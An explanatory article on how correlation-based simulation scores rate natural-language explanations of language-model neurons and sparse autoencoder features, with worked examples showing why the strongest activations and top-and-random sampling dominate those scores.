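# Correlation scores for explanations of neurons and features: why the strongest activations dominate them

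## How an explanation of a neuron or feature is scored

In automated interpretability, one language model writes short explanations of what the internal components of another respond to, such as "legal terms and court case references". A large model has too many components for people to check every explanation, so researchers score explanations automatically. The oldest of these scores is a correlation. A language model reads the explanation and a passage of text, then predicts how strongly the component will respond to each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, introduced this method. OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early model that is very small by today's standards.

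### Neurons, features and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and then predicts the next token. A neuron computes one number in those lists, called its activation on that token. It multiplies numbers from earlier in the model by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. If the activation is zero or close to it, the neuron is silent. A high activation means the neuron is responding to something in the text so far.

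Neurons are awkward things to explain, because many of them fire in several unrelated contexts and no single phrase fits. The usual guess at the reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over a combination of them. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding these combinations. It is a small separate network, which researchers train on the internal numbers of the model they want to study. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it takes the list of numbers $x$ that the model holds for one token and computes

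$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of $c$ is the activation of one feature, and $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to rebuild $x$ as a sum of fixed directions, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make this quantity small:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c\rVert_1$$

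The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sum of all the feature activations times a constant $\alpha$. Training therefore pushes a feature's activation to zero on any token where firing would reduce the reconstruction error by less than it would increase the right-hand term. For most features, that is nearly every token.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) studied autoencoders in which fewer than 60 features are active at once. One of these autoencoders has about 131,000 features, so its average feature fires on fewer than one token in 2,000. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 30% of its features fired 200 times or fewer, and 15% never fired.

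Neurons and features both give one number per token, so the same scoring methods work for either, and "unit" here means either one. When a unit fires, the strength of its activations varies widely. Cunningham and colleagues describe the activations of their features as heavy-tailed. The small share of firings with the highest values are the unit's peak activations, and those above zero but far below the peaks are its weak activations.

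### Explain, simulate, compare

To score an explanation, researchers first run the model over a large body of text and record the unit's activation on every token. Cunningham and colleagues took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and rescaled each feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They then gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments on which the feature fired most strongly, with the rescaled activation for every token, and asked it to suggest when the feature fires. A model in this role is called the explainer, and its answer is the explanation.

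A model acting as the simulator then gets the explanation and some fresh text, and predicts the activation on each token without seeing the true activations. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 because the procedure needs the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which OpenAI's public interface provided for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4. Their fresh text was another five strongly activating fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. The simulation score is the correlation between the simulated and true activations on those tokens.

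Scores varied among the first few features in one layer of a small model. An explanation about the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55. "Parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means that the predicted activations had a slight tendency to fall when the actual activations rose.

Later work has largely kept this loop. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which compares designs of sparse autoencoder, used Google's Gemini Flash as both explainer and simulator, again with activations as whole numbers from 0 to 10, on 1,000 features per autoencoder. An autoencoder with random, untrained weights scored markedly worse, but its average score was still clearly different from zero, so a modest positive score means little by itself. Most evaluations of how interpretable sparse autoencoder features are still use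 a pipeline of this kind, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026).

A low score can result from a poor explanation or a poor simulator. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on the OpenAI work, reports that larger simulators did better but still fell short of human performance in those experiments.

### Comparing two series of numbers

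Suppose a unit has the explanation "words for going back", and the simulator has to predict the unit's activations on a ten-token sentence. The sentence and its values are invented.

| Token | She | turned | back | at | dusk | and | returned | to | her | home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

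The simulator got the two strong firings about right, missed two weak ones ("turned" and "to"), and gave a small false alarm on "home". The Pearson correlation turns this comparison into one number. With $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$, $p_t$ for the predicted one, and a bar for the average over all tokens, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(p_t-\bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t-\bar{p})^2}}$$

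Each token's contribution to the numerator is the true value minus its average, multiplied by the prediction minus its average. This product is positive when the true value and the prediction are both above or both below their averages. The denominator rescales the sum so that $r$ runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means no linear relation. In the example, both averages are 2. The token "back" contributes 7 × 7 = 49, "returned" contributes 6 × 7 = 42, and all the other tokens together contribute 22. The numerator is therefore 113, the denominator is about 117.7, and $r$ is 0.96. When a test has several texts, OpenAI's released code pools all their tokens and computes $r$ once (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*).

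Pearson correlation does not depend on the scale or offset of the predictions. If the simulator had doubled every prediction, or added 3 to each, $r$ would still be 0.96. This is useful because an explanation in words can hardly convey the absolute size of an activation. But Chen points out that a nonlinear transformation, such as taking square roots, will generally change the score even if it keeps the predictions in the same order.

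Spearman correlation is also unaffected by bending that preserves the order of the values. It replaces each value with its rank in its own series, then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The series 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 100 have the same order, so their Spearman correlation is exactly 1, while their Pearson correlation is 0.87. If tied values share their average rank, the Spearman correlation on the ten-token sentence is only 0.61.

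Precision and recall depend only on whether the unit fires, not on how strongly. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, and recall is the share of real firings that the simulator predicted. The simulator predicted a firing on three tokens and was right about two, so precision is 0.67. The unit fired on four tokens and the simulator predicted two of them, so recall is 0.50.

So one set of ten predictions gets 0.96, 0.61, 0.67 or 0.50, and there is no mistake in any of the four calculations.

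### Three separate choices

Any published score depends on three decisions: which examples the explainer gets, which texts the score is computed on, and which formula compares the two series. These decisions are easy to confuse, partly because a preference for the strongest examples can affect either of the first two.

Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 40 activating examples per feature and varied how they picked them. When the explainer saw only the strongest examples, its explanations were concise and specific but failed to describe the feature's weaker activations. When it saw examples from the whole range of strengths, its explanations covered more but were sometimes too broad to capture anything meaningful. The team could see this difference only because it chose the scoring examples separately, using 100 activating examples spread over the whole range and 100 non-activating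 ones, whatever the explainer had seen. Paulo and colleagues point out that the narrowness of the explanations would not have shown up if the activating examples used for scoring had also been only the strongest ones.

The choice of text can also change scores for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues varied one part of the pipeline at a time. On Pythia-160M, a small model, redrawing the activating examples at random from the same corpus accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The ten features that scored highest on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the explanations mattered much less when the evaluation texts were held fixed, so under that condition the score does reflect what an explanation means.

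Chen shows that a rule can score highly without using an explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations and scores, keeps 17-token examples cut so that the strongest activation usually falls on the middle token. Across 500 random features, a rule that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for all the others reaches an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. The best fixed-position rule gets only 0.015 on windows cut from ordinary text at random positions. On such windows, a simulator using an open model with 8 billion parameters scores 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The simulator's score is much lower than 0.73, but it is much better evidence that the explanations help predict activations, because it depends on having the right ones.

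Scores also differ in their formula. Pearson correlation was the original choice and is still common, but *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) follows the SAEBench benchmark, in which a model guesses whether the feature fires at all on each held-out text. The score is the share of correct guesses. Detection and fuzzing, two scores from Paulo and colleagues, also use yes-or-no judgments. A very weak activation counts as much as a very strong one in such scores, provided both are in the test set.

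### What a high score could mean

OpenAI described its best explanations, those scoring at least 0.8, as accounting for "most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". Readers can easily overlook "top-activating" and take the score as a measure of the explanation as a whole.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the explanations of 300 neurons with simulation scores of 0.8 or more. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences around words that fit the explanation, and checked whether the neuron fired on those words. To look for misses, they searched a corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. The neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. On average, precision was 0.64 and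 recall 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, had a correlation of only 0.1 with the simulation score. All 300 simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to lower any correlation, so the 0.1 should be discounted somewhat. The narrow range doesn't explain the low precision and recall.

Huang and colleagues attribute the poor precision to the choice of texts. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation also claims "2001". Ten test texts will probably not contain "2001", so the false claim will not lower the score. This does not explain the recall, because misses concern tokens on which the neuron does fire. And since the test treats firing as yes-or-no, a recall of 0.50 does not show whether the missed firings were strong or weak. In the invented sentence, the explanation missed the two weak firings, and the Pearson correlation was still 0.96.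 A high simulation score may therefore mean only that an explanation covers a unit's strongest firings.

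## A constructed feature: how Pearson correlation weights strong and weak firings

A made-up feature is the easiest way to see how much of a feature's behaviour an explanation can leave out and still score close to 1. We can model it on a real feature from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of the AI company Anthropic. The real feature's strongest activations are almost entirely on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker activations also include similar bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

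Suppose that a feature of this sort is silent on 9,900 tokens out of 10,000. On 80 tokens about other landmarks its activation is 1, and on 20 tokens about the bridge it is 10. These numbers are invented, and all the scores for this 10,000-token example are arithmetic on them, not experimental results. Now take three explanations:

- Explanation A is "the Golden Gate Bridge". It covers the 20 peaks and nothing else.
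- Explanation B is "landmarks, including the Golden Gate Bridge". It covers all 100 firings but gives no hint that some are ten times stronger than others.
- Explanation C is "landmarks other than the Golden Gate Bridge". It covers only the 80 weak activations.

To exclude simulator errors, assume the simulator predicts 1 on every token the explanation covers and 0 on the rest. Any other positive constant in place of 1 would give the same scores. Assume also that the feature fires on every landmark in the text, so the simulator never predicts 1 where the feature is inactive.

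With $N$ for the number of tokens, the Pearson formula can take a form that needs only sums:

$$r = \frac{\sum a_t p_t - \frac{1}{N}\sum a_t \sum p_t}{\sqrt{\sum a_t^2 - \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum a_t\right)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum p_t^2 - \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum p_t\right)^2}}$$

The activations add up to 80 × 1 + 20 × 10 = 280, and their squares add up to 80 × 1 + 20 × 100 = 2,080. The first square root is therefore √(2,080 − 7.84), or about 45.5, for all three explanations. The rest of the formula depends on which tokens the explanation covers.

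| Explanation | Tokens covered | Sum of $a_t p_t$ | Numerator | Denominator | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the 20 peaks | 20 | 200 | 199.44 | 203.37 | 0.98 |
| B: all 100 firings, no strengths | 100 | 280 | 277.20 | 452.93 | 0.61 |
| C: the 80 weak activations | 80 | 80 | 77.76 | 405.52 | 0.19 |

Explanation A, which identifies only 20 of the 100 firings, has a much higher correlation than explanation B, which identifies all of them but not their strength. A score based only on whether the feature fires would rank the three explanations differently. B has perfect precision and recall, so its F1 score is 1, while C scores 0.89 and A scores 0.33.

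### Why the peaks dominate

The feature is silent so often that its average activation is only 0.028. The terms with $1/N$ in the formula correct for averages, and here they are tiny: 7.84 against 2,080, for instance. Without them, the formula shrinks to

$$r \approx \frac{\sum a_t p_t}{\sqrt{\sum a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum p_t^2}}$$

Silent tokens now contribute nothing to any of the three sums, unless the simulator predicts a firing there. Take a simulator that predicts the exact activation on some set of tokens $S$ and zero everywhere else. Both $\sum a_t p_t$ and $\sum p_t^2$ are then equal to the sum of $a_t^2$ over $S$, and so

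$$r \approx \frac{\sum_{S} a_t^2}{\sqrt{\sum a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{S} a_t^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{S} a_t^2}{\sum a_t^2}}$$

The score is approximately the square root of $S$'s share of the sum of squared activations. The peaks contribute 2,000 of the 2,080 total, which gives √(2,000/2,080) ≈ 0.98. The weak activations contribute the other 80, which gives 0.20, slightly above the exact 0.19 because the approximation ignores the averages.

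Squaring makes one peak count as much as 100 weak activations, and the feature has only 80. An explanation that missed one peak but gave every other strength correctly would score 0.976, slightly below explanation A, which misses all 80 weak activations. The square root further raises the scores of partial explanations. One that covers half of the summed squares gets 0.71, and one that covers a quarter gets 0.50.

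Explanation A's coverage of the feature can be measured in at least three ways. It covers 20% of the firings, 71% of the summed activation (200 out of 280) and 96% of the summed squares. A decent argument for using the squares, as Pearson correlation does, is that autoencoders train on squared reconstruction error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a feature's importance as its expected squared activation, which approximates how much the feature contributes to reducing that error. Someone interested in reconstruction should focus mostly on the strongest activations. Someone who wants to know what to conclude when the feature fires on a new text should count firings instead, and explanation A would give the wrong reason for four out of five firings.

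### What an explanation without strengths can score

Explanation B gets every firing right, so its 0.61 comes entirely from the missing strengths. The loss has a simple formula. Let $m$ be the mean of the nonzero activations and $s$ their standard deviation, and suppose there are $k$ of them. A perfect yes/no prediction has $\sum a_t p_t = km$ and $\sum p_t^2 = k$, while $\sum a_t^2 = k(m^2 + s^2)$. Putting these into the short formula gives

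$$r^2 \approx \frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2} = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{CV}^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CV} = \frac{s}{m}$$

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the 10,000-token example, $m$ is 2.8 and $s$ is 3.6, so CV is about 1.29, $r^2$ is 0.38 and $r$ is 0.61.

The ratio $(\sum a_t)^2 / \sum a_t^2$ gives the number of equally strong firings that would be as spread out as the real ones. For the constructed feature, it is 280²/2,080, or about 38. The feature has 100 firings, so this is 38% of them, which is also the $r^2$ of explanation B. Gao and colleagues use the same ratio to estimate how many vocabulary tokens are affected when they switch a feature off.

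The formula bears on an argument by Paulo and colleagues for replacing the simulation score with yes/no judgments. Features are so sparse, they reason, that a yes/no predictor could capture most of their variance. It would predict the average nonzero activation whenever it expects a firing, and zero otherwise. The share of variance that such a predictor captures, if it is always right about the firings, is $r^2$. But sparsity hardly enters into it. If the feature fires on a fraction $q$ of tokens, the exact formula is

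$$r^2 = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{1-q}}$$

The constructed feature fires on 1% of tokens, and the yes/no predictor captures 37% of its variance. If the firings were ten times rarer, with the same mix of strengths, the predictor would still capture only 38%. It captures more than half the variance of a sparse feature only when the CV of the firing strengths is below 1, and Paulo and colleagues are right about features that meet this condition. They argue from sparsity and do not measure how much firing strengths vary.

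They also say that simulation scoring mostly comes down to identifying the tokens with nonzero activations, and they found that fuzzing, which tests exactly that, was the closest to simulation among their scores. But for a feature with a large CV, the simulation score must depend on more than identifying these tokens, because explanation A misses 80 of the 100 and still scores 0.98.

An appendix to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that showing a feature fires if and only if some concept is present is not enough to understand the feature. One also has to explain why it fired as strongly as it did, or claim that the strength has no significance. Both explanations are incomplete by that standard, so B is not simply a better explanation whose merit Pearson correlation fails to reflect. What A leaves out lowers its correlation only a little.

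Under the exact formula, the scores also depend on the test text. Removing silent tokens until half of the remaining tokens are firings, with the same mix of weak and strong, lowers explanation B's score from 0.61 to 0.48 and raises A's slightly to 0.99. A test that oversamples active passages, as OpenAI's 2023 score does with its top-and-random sample, can therefore penalise an explanation more heavily for failing to predict firing strengths than a test on ordinary text would.

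### When the contrast fades

The gap between A and B depends on how different the firings are. Keep the 80 weak activations at 1 and vary the strength of the 20 peaks:

| Strength of the peaks | CV | A: the 20 peaks | B: all 100 firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

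When all firings are equally strong, explanation A scores only the square root of the share of firings it covers, while B scores 1. The two scores are equal when the peaks are about 3.2 times as strong as the weak activations. For any sparse feature with two levels of strength, the break-even ratio is about $1 + 1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the fraction of firings that are peaks. The rarer the peaks, the stronger they must be for A to match B. If only 1% of firings are peaks, the ratio is 11.

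Real activations don't come in just two levels, so the next table repeats the comparison for some smooth distributions. The feature is inactive on nearly all tokens. Both predictors are again yes/no, with one marking exactly the tokens where the feature fires and the other marking exactly the strongest fifth of those firings.

| Shape of the nonzero activations | CV | Strongest fifth only | All firings |
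|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every strength from 0 to the maximum is equally common | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Half-normal: the right half of a bell curve centred on 0 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Exponential: common near 0, with a steadily thinning tail | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Log-normal: a longer tail (the logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1) | 1.31 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The contrast is smaller here than in the constructed feature, even at a similar CV, because the strongest fifth of a log-normal feature's activations ranges from moderate to very large, and a flat prediction fits that range poorly. Still, from the exponential shape onwards, an explanation that covers only the strongest fifth of firings scores higher than one that covers all of them but ignores their strengths.

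### How strengths vary in real autoencoders

There is little published evidence about which of these shapes real features have, and it consists mostly of histograms of a few features and passing remarks. The obvious statistic to collect is the CV of each feature's nonzero activations, for a few thousand features. This would take one pass over some text, but no such survey seems to exist.

The remarks mostly suggest a large spread. Cunningham and colleagues called the activations of their features heavy-tailed, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* assumes that a feature can fire at "a very wide range of different possible strengths". Neither description is precise enough to distinguish an exponential shape from a log-normal one. Templeton and colleagues plotted the nonzero activations of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but gave no means or standard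 deviations in the text. They chose these features because they were easy to interpret, and they warn that the four are not representative.

Other researchers have noticed features with more than one typical strength. Gao and colleagues report anecdotally that activation distributions often have several peaks, especially in early layers. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that edit a text to make a chosen feature fire, includes some features with two peaks among its 205 hand-picked ones because others had described such features as particularly high in quality. These features roughly resemble the constructed one, but the size of the effect still depends on how far apart the peaks are and how many firings belong to each.

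Gao and colleagues describe one real feature in enough detail for a rough calculation. They found it in every GPT-2 autoencoder they examined by hand. It responds to the first token of a text, but it is active on about 30% of all tokens. Its activation on first tokens is typically between 14.6 and 14.8. Most of its activations are much smaller, come later in the text and look uninterpretable. The texts were 64 tokens long, so only about one firing in 19 can be on a first token. The paper doesn't give the size of the small activations. If these were all 1, the explanation "the first token" would score 0.97, and an explanation that identified every firing but not its strength would score 0.43. If they were all 3, the scores would be 0.79 and 0.76. The feature is a real example of the contrast between A and B, but it is atypical because it is one of the densest in the autoencoder.

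*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) includes a histogram of 128,000 activations of a feature for possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her". About 99% of them are smaller than 0.00002, and the rest form a long tail. Other features that the researchers looked at had roughly the same shape. This autoencoder had no sparsity penalty and no function that sets small values to exactly zero, so its tiny values may be ones that another autoencoder would record as zero. The histogram therefore can't show how much the genuine firings vary.

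Artificial features can be at the other extreme, with firings of nearly equal strength. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate data from 16,384 features that they define themselves, to check whether an autoencoder recovers them. Each feature's firings have an average strength between 4 and 5 and a standard deviation typically around 0.5, so the CV is about 0.1. At that CV, a perfect yes/no prediction scores 0.99, and one restricted to the strongest fifth of firings scores about 0.51. A further step scales many of the features by the strength of a broader "parent" feature, which must add some spread. These settings are design choices, not measurements of a language model. Tests of explanation scores on data like this would barely show the strongest activations dominating.

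The type of autoencoder matters too, because some types remove weak activations. *Jumping Ahead* explains that a feature's input is often slightly positive even when the concept is absent, and the ReLU function lets these small values through. Lowering the bias $b$ removes them but subtracts the same amount from every genuine firing. Subtracting 4 from firings of 5 and 10, for example, leaves 1 and 6, so their ratio rises from 2 to 6 and CV goes up. The paper's JumpReLU function instead sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 2, the constructed feature would lose its 80 weak activations and keep 20 equal peaks. Its CV would be 0, and explanation A would be complete, with a score of 1.

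In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) forced every activation in an autoencoder to be 0 or 1. With these activations, a perfect yes/no explanation always scores 1, and an explanation that covers a fifth of the firings scores about 0.45, whichever fifth it covers. Forcing the activations to be binary increased the reconstruction error, so their strengths had been carrying information that the autoencoder used.

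## OpenAI's 2023 score and its top-and-random sample

The calculations for explanations A, B and C used every token of the text. This is rarely practical with real units, because a language model has to predict an activation for each token, and a unit that fires on one token in 10,000 fires only about five times in 50,000 tokens of ordinary text. When OpenAI published the simulation score in May 2023, it tested each explanation on five short texts on which the neuron fires very strongly and five random ones. Because of this mix, called a top-and-random sample, some mistakes in an explanation almost never affect its score.

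### How OpenAI built the score

OpenAI explained the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that OpenAI recorded the neurons' activations on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, or 3.8 million tokens in all. GPT-4 then explained each neuron using the five excerpts in which the neuron's activation on any single token was highest. Atkinson and Feucht instead report 50,000 texts, with the top 20 used for explanations. Either way, GPT-4 worked from fewer than one excerpt in 2,000. OpenAI had found that excerpts with strong activations produced better explanations than random ones.

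GPT-4 was also the simulator. For each token, it assigned probabilities to the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation was the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, 70% on 0 and 30% on 10 gives a predicted activation of 3. GPT-4 saw only the text up to the token whose activation it was predicting. The ten scoring texts were again 64 tokens long, for a total of 640 tokens per neuron.

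OpenAI released more text for each neuron than the score uses. Its description of the data, reproduced on the code index Ecosyste.ms, lists the top-activating texts, random samples from several quantiles of activation and a completely random sample. According to a later note on the same page, OpenAI had by mistake computed the activations with a slightly different version of GPT-2's activation function. In GPT-2 small, the median error was 0.009, and one value in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. Errors of this size probably don't matter for strong activations but could matter for the very weakest.

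Most scores were low. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Chen finds an average of 0.160 and a median of 0.099 in a random sample of 400 neurons from all layers. Lee and colleagues reran the procedure with GPT-3.5 as the simulator and got 0.12 on random neurons. Over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, OpenAI's threshold for a good explanation.

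OpenAI also searched for directions, or combinations of neurons, that would be easier to explain. It started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to increase the correlation with the simulated activations, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of individual neurons. High scores were therefore possible with this sample and simulator, at least for directions optimized for the score.

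### Why half of the texts are strong ones

Atkinson and Feucht report two reasons for mixing top and random texts. First, neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may not represent their activations well. Second, a neuron with several unrelated meanings may have no simple explanation, and OpenAI wanted to know whether its method would work if someone solved that problem. The texts that activate a neuron most strongly are a reasonable place to look, since they often have more in common than all the texts that activate it.

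On random text, the neuron's other contexts affect the score again. OpenAI's release includes a list titled "Neurons that score high on random, possibly monosemantic?", where "monosemantic" means that a neuron responds to only one thing. The researchers evidently saw a high score on random text as a sign that an explanation might describe everything the neuron responds to.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that each have one meaning, so there is less reason than with neurons to test an explanation only on the strongest activations. But these features fire so rarely that a random sample of text is even less likely to include examples of them firing.

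Cunningham and colleagues gave the second point as their reason for using the mix. They thought random fragments were better in principle, given a large enough sample, but 640 random tokens would probably include strong activations for only the most common features. For the random half, they used only fragments in which the feature's activation varied, which ruled out fragments where it never fired. They skipped any feature with fewer than 20 such fragments among their 50,000. Those 50,000 fragments contain 3.2 million tokens, so the procedure left out any feature that fired on fewer than about one token in 160,000.

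They also recomputed the scores using only random fragments, because mixing large and small activations might make the task too easy. The scores fell significantly, as they had in OpenAI's experiments. Autoencoder features still scored higher than the alternatives, such as individual neurons and random directions, especially in early layers.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the random-only scores are too low because activations are heavy-tailed, so a small random sample usually misses the few very strong firings and underestimates the correlation on all text. They are right about that correlation, but it depends mostly on those same few firings. In the 10,000-token example, explanation A scores 0.98 on all the text, but if the firings are scattered independently, about 28% of random samples of 640 tokens contain no peak. In those samples, explanation A predicts no activation on any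 token and gets no score, because correlation is undefined for a series that never varies. Someone interested in the correlation on all text should call this a sampling failure, but someone interested in typical firings could say that the sample accurately shows how little explanation A covers.

### How weak activations drop out

A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 will fire an average of 0.03 times in the 320 tokens of five random fragments. Typical weak activations could appear only in those fragments, so nearly all samples contain none.

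Suppose the constructed feature's 100 firings, still 80 weak activations of 1 and 20 peaks of 10, are spread over a million tokens instead of 10,000, with no more than one firing in any fragment. About 97% of samples made of five top fragments and five random ones then contain no weak activation. If the random fragments must contain a firing, as in Cunningham and colleagues' version, an average of four out of the five will contain a weak activation. The table gives the scores for a typical sample of each kind, again calculated from invented numbers.

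| Test text | Firings in it | A: the peaks | B: all firings, no strengths | C: the weak activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 tokens | 20 peaks, 80 weak | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Five top and five random fragments | 5 peaks | 1.00 | 1.00 | no score |
| Five top fragments and five random ones with a firing | 6 peaks, 4 weak | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Ten random fragments | none (in 94% of samples) | no score | no score | no score |

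With five top and five random fragments, explanations A and B make identical predictions. Explanation A is wrong about 80% of the feature's firings, but the sample contains no tokens that would show this. Explanation B also benefits, because all the firings in the sample are equally strong, so its failure to distinguish strengths doesn't lower its score. Adding firing tokens without changing the mix of strengths would have lowered B's score, but the top half of the sample also changes that mix, which has a much larger effect here.

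If each random fragment must contain a firing, the sample includes weak activations again, but explanation A still scores 1.00 after rounding. Those four firings have almost no effect on the Pearson correlation compared with the six peaks. Better sampling alone therefore doesn't make the score sensitive to weak activations.

Real firings are less scattered than this. A passage about the Golden Gate Bridge may well mention other bridges, so the top fragments will also contain some weak activations, but in the same contexts as the peaks. An explanation is more likely to be wrong about weak activations in unrelated texts, and the sample includes few of those activations.

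An experiment by Lee and colleagues is consistent with this, although they designed it to make explanations cheaper. OpenAI's prompt lists every token of the five excerpts with its activation. Lee and colleagues tried a simpler prompt that contains the plain text and a list of the tokens whose activations are at or above the 90th percentile, without any activation values. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the average was 0.121 for the original prompt and 0.124 for the simpler one, which is not a significant difference.

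Withholding the weaker activations from the explainer did not lower the score. The format may account for the gain with GPT-3.5, because long lists of tokens and numbers are hard to read, and Lee and colleagues found that extra information tended to make results worse. The experiment can't show that the explanations were equally good on weak activations, because a score on top-and-random texts would probably not have changed much if they had become worse there.

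### How false alarms drop out

On ordinary text, an explanation that is too broad will produce many false alarms, but a small sample may contain none.

Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens out of 1,000,000, always with the same strength and always on the word "stop" after "don't". The word "stop" occurs 1,000 times in total. The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every firing, so its recall is 1, but only one in ten of its predicted firings is real, so its precision is 0.1. Its correlation with the activations on all the text is

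$$r = \frac{100 - \dfrac{100 \times 1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}}{\sqrt{100 - 0.01}\,\sqrt{1{,}000 - 1}} \approx 0.32$$

The same explanation, "the word 'stop'", can also be scored on five top fragments, each with one "don't stop" and no other "stop", and five random fragments. The random fragments total 320 tokens and contain, on average, 0.29 of the 900 occurrences of "stop" without "don't". If those occurrences are scattered independently, about 75% of samples contain none of them. In these samples the correlation is exactly 1, the same as for the correct explanation. One false alarm would lower the score only to 0.91, and the average over all samples is about 0.98.

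The Pearson formula has no built-in preference for broad explanations. For a rare unit whose firings are all equally strong, it is close to

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

Precision and recall affect the score in the same way, so an explanation that is far too narrow should score as badly on all text as one that is far too broad. "'Don't stop' in song lyrics" would be too narrow in this way if 10 of the 100 firings are in song lyrics. The narrow and broad explanations get very different scores on the top-and-random sample.

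| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Score on all text | Average score on top-and-random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word 'stop'" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| "'Don't stop' in song lyrics" | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

In nearly six out of ten samples, the narrow explanation covers none of the five firings, and the average counts those samples as zero. The narrow explanation makes its mistakes on tokens where the feature fires, which every sample includes, while the broad explanation makes its mistakes on tokens where it doesn't fire, which are included only by chance.

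Cunningham and colleagues' condition on the random fragments would not help with this, because it admits only fragments in which the feature fires somewhere. A fragment with "stop" but no "don't stop" could never be in the sample, so a false alarm would count only if it were in the same fragment as a real firing. The condition makes weak activations easier to sample but excludes most false alarms.

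Scoring on random text alone would take about 780 fragments to include five real firings of this feature, 78 times as many as the ten that OpenAI used. Those fragments would also contain about 45 false alarms. Avoiding the extra scoring is the main practical argument for the top-and-random sample, and a serious one if there are hundreds of thousands of units to score.

### The "don't stop" neuron

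The "stop" example comes from a real GPT-2 neuron that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" still gets a high score. Leo Gao discovered the neuron and, according to the credits of the paper by Bills and colleagues, was also the first to notice that the explanations were overly broad, so the team that invented the score knew about the problem.

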